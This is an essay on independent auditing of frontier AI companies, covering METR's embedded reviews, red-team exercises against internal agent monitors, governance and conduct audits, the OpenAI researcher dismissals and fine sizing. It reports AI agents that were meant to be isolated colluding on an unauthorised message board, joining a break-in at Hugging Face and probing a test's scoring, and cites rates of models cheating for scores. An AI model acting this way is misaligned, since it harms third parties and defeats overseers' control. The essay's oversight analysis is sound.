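METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this kind of training, a model tries a task many times and is rewarded for success. METR can examine versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts of the model's attempts and OpenAI's monitoring records. It will set its own priorities, but only within this run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor the company's AI agents.

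Transluce will look for gaps and possible improvements in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in training. Goodfire's debugging work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. But Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

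Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo can report this if the logs show it, but needs OpenAI's confirmation if nobody kept the logs. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI the most control over the report where its records are worst. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

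Mowshowitz thinks these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Because OpenAI linked the terms to the White House Accord without mentioning that promise, he suspects that the company is retreating to the weaker commitment, though he hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger one.

The wording of the agreements supports Mowshowitz's criticism. An employee who notices something strange in another project can usually go and ask about it, whereas METR's assessment covers one training run. That run is a sensible place to start because it is OpenAI's largest, but finding no problems in it would be little evidence about the others. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans further embedded work. Mowshowitz's suspicion will look weaker if the next agreements let assessors follow a problem into any project.

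### What METR's reviews have found

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it moved into the company's offices. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its current models is acceptably low. METR checks the argument and publishes its own assessment.

The first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on sabotage, in which Anthropic argued that its models didn't pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions and got more evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest, and its methods wouldn't have worked against a company trying to game the review.

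In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. As in October, METR also drew on its own earlier measurements of Claude models, and this time it added preliminary results from tests it hadn't yet released. An auditor with its own test results is less dependent on what the company chooses to share.

The May 2026 review shows why this matters. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers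 to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR added that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. An auditor deciding before the release wouldn't have had all of this evidence, so it might have had to reject the same claim.

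METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also notes that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on evidence the company hadn't published, and that METR didn't check whether Anthropic was right not to publish it.

METR has also tested the companies' defences directly. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several new weaknesses. In October, according to its list of updates, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also found new weaknesses. These exercises covered only part of each company's safety work, but they show that a small team can learn a lot in three weeks if it is free to try things.

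Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to order an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't used it. METR nevertheless reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz also thought it odd that Anthropic hadn't treated cyberattacks as a core threat. If outsiders review a report one section at a time, someone also needs to check whether the report omits any important risks.

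### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood investigated the narrower question of what the agents had done and why. They read the agents' transcripts and visited OpenAI.

METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

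Reuters reports that investigators from METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had been limited to two days, they would have had to rely on incomplete evidence, so a contract for this kind of work should let investigators extend their stay and ask for missing records.

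OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

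They deserve credit for admitting this. Their admission is also a good argument for giving investigators a legal right to enter after a serious incident, because they could then write a harsh report without worrying that the next company wouldn't let them in. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too.

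### Choosing a conclusion

Financial auditors use four standard conclusions, and AI auditors could adopt them. The table applies each one to a developer that claims it tested all 12 of its new models before its staff used them.

| Conclusion | When the auditor should use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The evidence is sufficient, and the claim holds in every important respect | The developer tested all 12 models in time |
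| Qualified | The claim holds apart from a limited problem, or one limited area that the auditor couldn't check | The developer tested 11 in time, but staff used the other for nine days before its tests finished |
| Adverse | The problems are so serious or widespread that the claim as a whole is wrong | The developer tested only five in time |
| Unable to conclude | Too much evidence is missing to support any overall opinion | The developer wouldn't provide its access logs |

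The conclusion also depends on which claim the auditor is judging. METR's May review would be clean if the claim were that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but adverse if the claim were that Anthropic's report proved this. A single grade for both claims would hide the most useful thing METR found. The auditor should also state the assurance level beside the conclusion, since a clean AAL-1 audit may deserve less confidence than a qualified AAL-3 audit.

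A company that expected an adverse conclusion might prefer to withhold its logs and receive an inconclusive one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. A watchdog could also treat an inconclusive audit as a failed one unless the company had a valid excuse, such as a privacy law that prevented it from sharing the records.

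The report should give the auditor's conclusion, reasoning and recommendations, and list everything the auditor didn't examine. Brundage and colleagues would send the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public could get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

### Correcting facts without changing the findings

A company should be able to see a draft before publication so it can point out mistakes. For example, an engineer may know that a strange log entry came from a broken clock. But the company may also argue for gentler wording. Changing "the company ignored two warnings" to "the company received two warnings" would remove the finding that the company ignored them, even though the new sentence is true.

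Brundage and colleagues would let the company comment only at set points in the audit. The auditor would record the company's objections and include them in the final report where appropriate. A watchdog could do this by giving the company ten working days to list factual errors and provide evidence for each correction. The auditor would decide which corrections to accept, and the company could publish a reply beside the report. Missing the deadline wouldn't delay publication.

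METR has found another way to limit this influence. When Anthropic planned to revise its report on automated research in response to the May review, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. Anthropic could fix its mistakes, and readers could still see what METR had thought of the original report.

Auditors can also write down their questions, measurements and pass marks before they see any results. If a company later asked for a different pass mark, everyone would know it had already learned its score.

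### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

An auditor that works for several developers can compare them, but it may also unintentionally pass secrets between them. For example, an evaluator who has seen how Anthropic made its training more efficient will still know this when she audits OpenAI.

METR deals with this by separating its teams. Clubic reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. METR (2026) also lets its researchers see only transcripts from models they have permission to access, and restricts which programs can run on its computers. Companies do something similar during mergers, when a "clean team" studies the other side's confidential records but takes no part in decisions where those records could give an unfair advantage.

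According to Reuters, the companies have discussed stricter measures, including having a developer's employees watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers could prevent some leaks, but they should stay out of interviews because employees are unlikely to criticise their managers in front of a colleague. The ban seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would be damaging because there are so few capable evaluators and the public would lose the chance to have one team compare several companies.

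METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), shows how such a comparison can work. It assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could act against their developers. METR first wrote a separate private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated in the public version that, except where noted, the companies hadn't made it leave out anything important to its conclusions. A watchdog with access to the private reports could check that statement, though readers of the public version can't.

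Auditors also become targets for thieves. In August METR disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers didn't reach anything sensitive. A developer might reasonably keep its model weights on its own premises and let auditors work there on monitored computers.

Confidentiality has to protect the auditor as well. If a developer can see the auditor's test questions, it may end up training its next model on them, even by accident. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view or keep these questions without permission. Auditors can also plant unusual phrases in the tests and check whether later models repeat them, which would show that those models were trained on the tests.

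### When a finding expires

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July 2026, before it released Claude Opus 5. METR's reviews appeared on 20 October and 5 November, and by then Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5. Readers could still learn from the reviews whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound, but not whether the same conclusion held for the newer models. METR had tested Opus 5.5 separately before its release.

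A new model makes some audit findings out of date but not others. If an auditor found in March that the board received all safety warnings, a model released in June wouldn't change that. But a finding that the company's best model can't carry out a serious cyberattack would no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose reassessing slow-changing matters, such as governance and security culture, once or twice a year, and others after a major training run, a release or an incident. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change daily, such as how a public model responds to dangerous requests.

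A developer could change a system without changing the model, for example by giving the model access to a web browser or relaxing a filter. An earlier test might then be poor evidence about the system people are using. The conditions attached to a finding should therefore cover the model's tools and safeguards, and the company should tell the auditor before it changes either.

Nobody has settled how large a change has to be before it requires a new audit. If every small update cancelled a finding, auditors would constantly have to repeat old tests. A watchdog could instead run a short set of tests after each update and order a full review if the results changed by more than an agreed amount, or if the company had removed a safeguard. Until that review was complete, the old finding would carry a warning or a lower assurance level.

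Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that would show who audits each company and what the auditor last concluded. It should also show when a finding has lapsed, because a company has little reason to take an old but flattering report off its website.

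## Checking a company's ethics and its fidelity to its stated purpose

Testing a model reveals little about the people who decide what to do with it. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the least likely to cheat for a good score, doing so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. An auditor could not tell from that figure whether OpenAI listened to employees who objected to a release or fired them.

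An auditor can examine a company's conduct and its purpose alignment. Conduct means whether the company tells the truth, how it treats people who disagree and how it handles conflicts of interest. Purpose alignment, which here refers to the company and not to an AI model's goals, means how well the company's decisions match its stated mission and commitments. A company could be honest and treat its staff well but spend almost nothing on the research it says it exists to do, or it could be so devoted to its mission that it misleads a regulator to protect that mission.

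Model tests assess an existing product, but customers and governments also have to trust the company with its next model. If that model fails a test a week before launch, the outcome depends on who can stop the launch and whether the engineer who saw the result dares to report it. Brundage and colleagues treat governance as one of three sources of risk, alongside software and hardware, and want auditors to see governance records.

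### How the audit works

The auditor collects the company's statements of purpose and ranks them by how firmly they bind the company. Its certificate of incorporation and its agreements with regulators come first, because a court can enforce them. A prospectus is also useful, since investors can sue over false statements in it. Published policies come next, followed by executives' speeches and posts. If a chief executive makes a promise on social media, the auditor should ask the board whether it is company policy and record the answer.

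Next, the auditor draws a random sample of the company's decisions, such as model releases and budget changes, and works out who made each one, what evidence they had and who objected. The official record may leave out disagreement or pressure. For example, a release memo might state that the safety team agreed, while messages from the night before show that the team wanted two more weeks and gave in when an executive refused to move the date.

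The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers twice a year, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute also wants OpenAI's leaders to lose their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. An auditor could count how often they have used that power. If they never have, they might respect the group's advice, or the group might avoid giving advice they would reject. The group's early drafts might show which explanation is right.

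To test honesty, the auditor can compare perhaps 30 of the company's public claims about safety and compliance with internal evidence from the same dates. The comparison should also cover lobbying, because the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. To check for conflicts of interest, the auditor can compare executives' outside investments with the contracts they approved.

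Budgets are often better evidence of a company's priorities than its mission statement. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, over four years. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team responsible, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating the group into its wider research.

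An auditor would have to settle what OpenAI's promise meant before checking whether the company kept it. Transformer describes it as 20% of the company's total computing power, which is a much larger commitment than 20% of what the company had when it made the promise. If a company had 100 units at the time of such a promise and 500 two years later, it would owe 100 units under Transformer's reading but only 20 under the narrower one. The auditor could then compare the amount owed with the records of who used the machines. Staff numbers need similar care, because a company can enlarge its safety team on paper by moving product engineers into it.

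Pay and promotion rules show what the company rewards. The auditor should read bonus formulas and the agreements employees sign when they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity so he could criticise the company. OpenAI later dropped the terms that had put departing employees' equity at risk.

The auditor can also check whether people who raise objections get promoted less often, although small numbers make this difficult. Suppose 30% of comparable staff were promoted last year, but only two of the 12 people who had formally objected to a release were. Chance alone would produce a result that low about a quarter of the time. The auditor would need to read the 12 personnel files to see what managers had written.

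A policy that protects dissent may not work in practice. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigation that cleared Sam Altman to rejoin OpenAI's board in 2024. An auditor can test whether a policy works by following several past complaints from the first report to the final decision. With the board's permission, the auditor could also submit a made-up concern and time how long it takes to reach a director.

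Finally, the auditor interviews and surveys staff in confidence. The auditor should pick the names from the payroll, because managers might otherwise suggest their happiest colleagues. It should also include former employees, with a written release from any agreement that would stop them from speaking. The company should see survey results only for groups large enough to hide individuals. If three people work on biological risks and one complains about the head of the team, leaving names off the survey won't hide who she is.

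### How many decisions to examine

Suppose 10% of a developer's release decisions bypassed the required safety review. If an auditor checks 20 decisions at random, the chance that all 20 went through review is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the auditor has about an 88% chance of finding at least one bypass. Detecting rarer bypasses as reliably requires a much larger sample.

| Share of decisions that bypassed review | Chance of finding at least one in 20 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
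|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |

These figures assume a very large number of decisions. A frontier developer might make only 40 in a year. If four of them bypassed review, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the four about 95% of the time. With so few decisions, the auditor should examine every major release and sample the smaller matters, such as minor updates and models that only employees use.

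An auditor who finds that all 20 sampled decisions went through review still can't conclude that the company always follows its procedure. Even if 14% of decisions bypassed review, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The auditor should therefore report the sample size and the bypass rate that the result makes unlikely.

The auditor also needs a complete list of decisions to sample from. A release that bypassed the review committee won't appear in the committee's minutes, so an auditor who samples only from the minutes would miss it. The auditor should build the list from records the committee doesn't control, such as logs of when employees or customers first used each version of a model.

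### OpenAI's foundation and its company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The Foundation owned about 26% of the PBC after the restructuring, but it appoints and can remove its directors.

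The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan because they oversee charities. They let it go ahead on conditions that included the following:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation and not the company, can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
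- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who don't sit on the company's board.

The one-year deadline fell on 28 October 2026, and an auditor could check compliance by comparing two lists of names. The mission-only rule is harder to check. If a board paper about delaying a model on safety grounds listed lost revenue as a reason to launch, that would be evidence of a breach. But directors could leave the revenue figures out of the paper and discuss them privately, so the auditor would also need to interview them.

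The overlap between the boards is a weakness because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they were supervising their own decisions. Two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board are better than one, but the others can easily outvote them. The committee's power to halt a release could be a stronger check, provided the committee gets test results early enough to use them and has staff who can interpret them. An auditor could check whether the committee has ever changed a release and, if it hasn't, read what it asked about the riskiest ones.

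Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee at the time of the restructuring, also co-founded Gray Swan. A conduct audit should record this connection and check how OpenAI and Gray Swan handled it. The connection doesn't make Gray Swan's favourable scores for OpenAI wrong, and iAfrica reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls its findings.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

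Anthropic is also a PBC, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public, and the prospectus describes an unusual division of power.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors have one vote per share but can't outvote the founders, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Anthropic intends the trust to have five independent trustees. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes them as financially disinterested and says they can't dismiss the chief executive directly.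 They would have to choose directors willing to do so.

Although the trust controls the board, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An auditor would want to know how the trustees use their powers, what information they receive without asking, and whether they have ever opposed management. The trustees didn't order an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. They may have been satisfied with the reviews Anthropic arranged itself, or reluctant to confront the company, and their minutes might show which.

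KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes another consequence of the trust's power. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", so the committee that nominates its directors doesn't have to be independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. This is legal and Anthropic disclosed it, but an auditor should check whether she takes part in choosing people who will judge her work or her brother's.

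Auditors can also use Anthropic's prospectus to check whether the company follows its stated purpose. In it, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or give up business opportunities. Mowshowitz, who reads the prospectus more critically, argues that the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. He adds that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down on its own. That last point is consistent with Dario Amodei's essays, in which he asks the whole industry to slow down. Still, an auditor should look for decisions in which the mission cost Anthropic money. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

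Delaware law does little to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose. In a listed company, shareholders can sue over how directors balance their duties if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But courts will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Members of the public have no such right. They also have little means of finding out whether the directors take the purpose seriously, which an audit could show.

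In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees warned against relying on "bespoke structures of corporate governance", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. They argued that such structures couldn't overcome AI companies' strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Both companies have since made their structures more elaborate, but how they treat a well-informed employee who disagrees may be better evidence of whether the structures work.

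### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's outside investigators.

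The Wall Street Journal interviewed both sides for an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones because it suspected them of passing secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help read the agents' logs. Some of the three had set their Signal messages to him to disappear.

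Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contacts with evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox, and had reported the incident immediately.

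OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders, who wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak.

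The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The researchers may have broken a real rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more harshly because they were critics. OpenAI says it keeps personnel matters private, which is reasonable, but an auditor could read the files in confidence.

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. The auditor could list everyone the company had caught using unapproved messaging apps or mishandling similar information over the past three years. If OpenAI had fired most, including people who never criticised it, its account would look stronger. If it had given most of them a warning, the auditor would ask what made these three cases worse. The list should include Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside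 researchers.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the case could make audits harder. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Embedded evaluators depend on such conversations to learn which records to request, so a company whose staff are afraid to talk could comply with every formal request and still reveal very little.

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can talk to auditors. Companies could approve a secure app, list the subjects employees mustn't discuss and specify who can grant exceptions. If a company wanted to dismiss someone who had worked with an auditor in the previous year, it could give its reasons in writing and let an independent lawyer review the case within 30 days. The auditor should be free to interview that person afterwards. These protections would have to let companies dismiss people who leak secrets, or companies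 will keep auditors away from their staff.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain safety employees at frontier developers when they report serious dangers to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it doesn't clearly protect an employee who tells a private evaluator such as METR. Lawmakers could extend the protection to employees who report to accredited auditors.

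### What other industries have tried

Bank supervisors have examined culture for more than a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank hired organisational psychologists and began to supervise behaviour and culture at financial firms. Its teams read documents, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings, where they note who speaks and whether anyone challenges the chief executive. When several sources show the same pattern, such as a board that never questions a dominant leader, the supervisors discuss it with the firm and ask for changes.

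Much of the published evidence for this approach comes from the Dutch bank's own case studies, which can't establish what would have happened without its intervention. They do show that outsiders can describe a company's culture in enough detail for the company to act.

In 2018, a panel appointed by Australia's banking regulator reported that success had made Commonwealth Bank complacent and that the bank was too slow to deal with risks such as money laundering. In response, the regulator made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital and had an independent reviewer track its progress in fixing the problems. It halved the capital requirement in 2020 and removed the rest in 2022. An AI watchdog could similarly respond to a finding about a company's culture by imposing a temporary condition and publishing a list of what the company must do to have it lifted.

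In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The owner had put production ahead of safety. Before the plant restarted in 2004, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered annual outside assessments of its safety culture for five years.

In 2014 Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes published a study of survey answers from 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear sites. Sites where workers rated the safety culture more highly tended to do better on several measures of performance. This suggests that confidential surveys reflect real differences between sites, but it doesn't establish that good culture caused the better results, since workers may also give higher ratings to a plant that is running smoothly.

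B Corp certification is a less encouraging precedent. B Lab, a nonprofit, certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards, and this certification is separate from the PBC legal form. For years a company needed 80 out of 200 points, so a high score on the environment could make up for a mediocre one on the treatment of workers. BrewDog, a Scottish brewer, was certified in early 2021. A few months later, former employees described a "culture of fear" in an open letter, and by the end of 2022 BrewDog was no longer a B Corp.

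In 2025 B Lab published new standards that set minimum requirements in each area. An AI watchdog should set such minimums from the start, so that a generous research budget can't make up for retaliation against an employee who reported a danger.

### How public scorecards compare firms

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known public comparison of AI companies' safety practices. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Four indicators concern governance and accountability. One covers a company's structure and legal mandate, and the other three cover its whistleblowing policy and how it treats people who speak up.

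Institute staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against absolute standards, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

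| Company | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The overall grade doesn't change much with a company's conduct in any one area, because each area counts for a sixth of it. If OpenAI's governance grade rose from a C to an A, its overall score would increase by only about a third of a point. The separate governance grade is more useful to a reader who cares about whistleblowing. Small differences in score, such as the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, mean nothing. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects general agreement or an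 average of As and Fs.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also says that focusing on practices that leave a public record may undervalue safety culture. Three of the F grades for governance went to companies that hadn't answered the survey, so those grades may partly reflect secrecy.

Other scorecards are narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch compared developers' efforts to prevent catastrophes, but he last updated it in September 2025. Gray Swan's tracker scores models on 17 benchmarks and doesn't assess how the companies behave.

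Scorecards can still help a conduct auditor decide where to look. An auditor who reads the comment on Meta's non-disparagement agreement, for example, could ask for every such agreement the company has enforced. Reviewers for the next edition of the index can also consider the dismissals at OpenAI, which happened after the July edition, though they won't have the personnel files.

### Objections to auditing ethics

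An auditor can check whether an AI company followed its own published limits without judging whether those limits are right. Reasonable people disagree about whether an AI company should work with the military, for example, and an auditor has no special authority to decide. A watchdog can also write common rules against lying to regulators or hiding a conflict of interest without settling deeper disputes, because few people would defend such conduct.

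An auditor could check a company's claim to have kept to its own red lines without deciding whether those red lines are the right ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's report, interviewers asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that the use hadn't crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. An auditor could ask what evidence Anthropic had for that claim, and whether its contracts let it find out how the system was used. If the company couldn't know, the auditor should report that nobody can verify whether the red lines were crossed.

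Some statements of purpose are too vague even for this approach, because no auditor can measure whether a decision "benefits all of humanity". The watchdog could ask each company to list a few decisions that would be inconsistent with its mission, then audit the company against that list. If a company refused, the auditor should say that its mission can't be audited.

Companies will, to some extent, stage good behaviour for the auditor. Managers might coach staff before interviews or hold a well-publicised meeting about speaking up. Two years of old messages, budgets and personnel files are much harder to fake, especially if the company doesn't know which decisions the auditor will sample. The auditor should give these records more weight than anything the company produced after it learned of the audit.

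Over time, though, executives who expect an auditor to read their messages may switch to phone calls or disappearing messages. The watchdog could require a short written record of every major release decision, including any objections, and treat a missing record as a breach. Employees would benefit from having their objections on file, even if managers kept the records only because an auditor would read them. The bigger danger is that auditors reward companies for their policies and training courses instead of their decisions, which was a weakness of certification in the chemical industry.

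The last objection is that a common measure would penalise companies with different but legitimate missions. Mistral made this complaint after finishing last in the index. The company, which develops open-weight models, told AFP that the institute's framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company hadn't answered the survey.

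Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the model. Companies also get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that position and still be honest and careful. But an open mission doesn't explain the lack of a full safety framework, which the institute recommended that Mistral publish.

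A watchdog can avoid much of the problem by reporting a company's conduct separately from its fidelity to its stated purpose. Every company would have to meet the same minimum rules on honesty, retaliation and conflicts of interest. The auditor would judge fidelity to purpose against each company's own commitments and publish the findings without combining them into a ranking. Mistral might then do well for keeping its promise of openness, while the auditor separately examined whether its models were safe enough to publish.

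## Setting the size of a sanction

A fine deters a company only if breaking the rule costs more, on average, than it brings in. The economist Gary Becker started the modern economic study of this problem with *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. On this view, offenders needn't have different motives from other people, only different costs and benefits. This is debatable for burglars, but it seems a reasonable description of a company whose finance staff can estimate those costs and benefits.

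### The basic condition

Let *G* be what a company gains from a breach, *F* the fine, and *p* the chance that the company is caught and has to pay. The company keeps *G* either way and pays *F* with probability *p*, so its average profit is *G* − *pF*. The breach doesn't pay if

*pF* > *G*.

This is the condition that kept members honest in the membership game, with dollars in place of invented units.

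If a law caps fines at 3% of yearly turnover, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion can be fined at most $1.5 billion. If the developer gains $0.5 billion by skipping some tests and launching early, that fine deters it only if *p* is above one third. If it gains $2 billion, even certain punishment won't deter it, because it would still be $0.5 billion better off after paying the fine.

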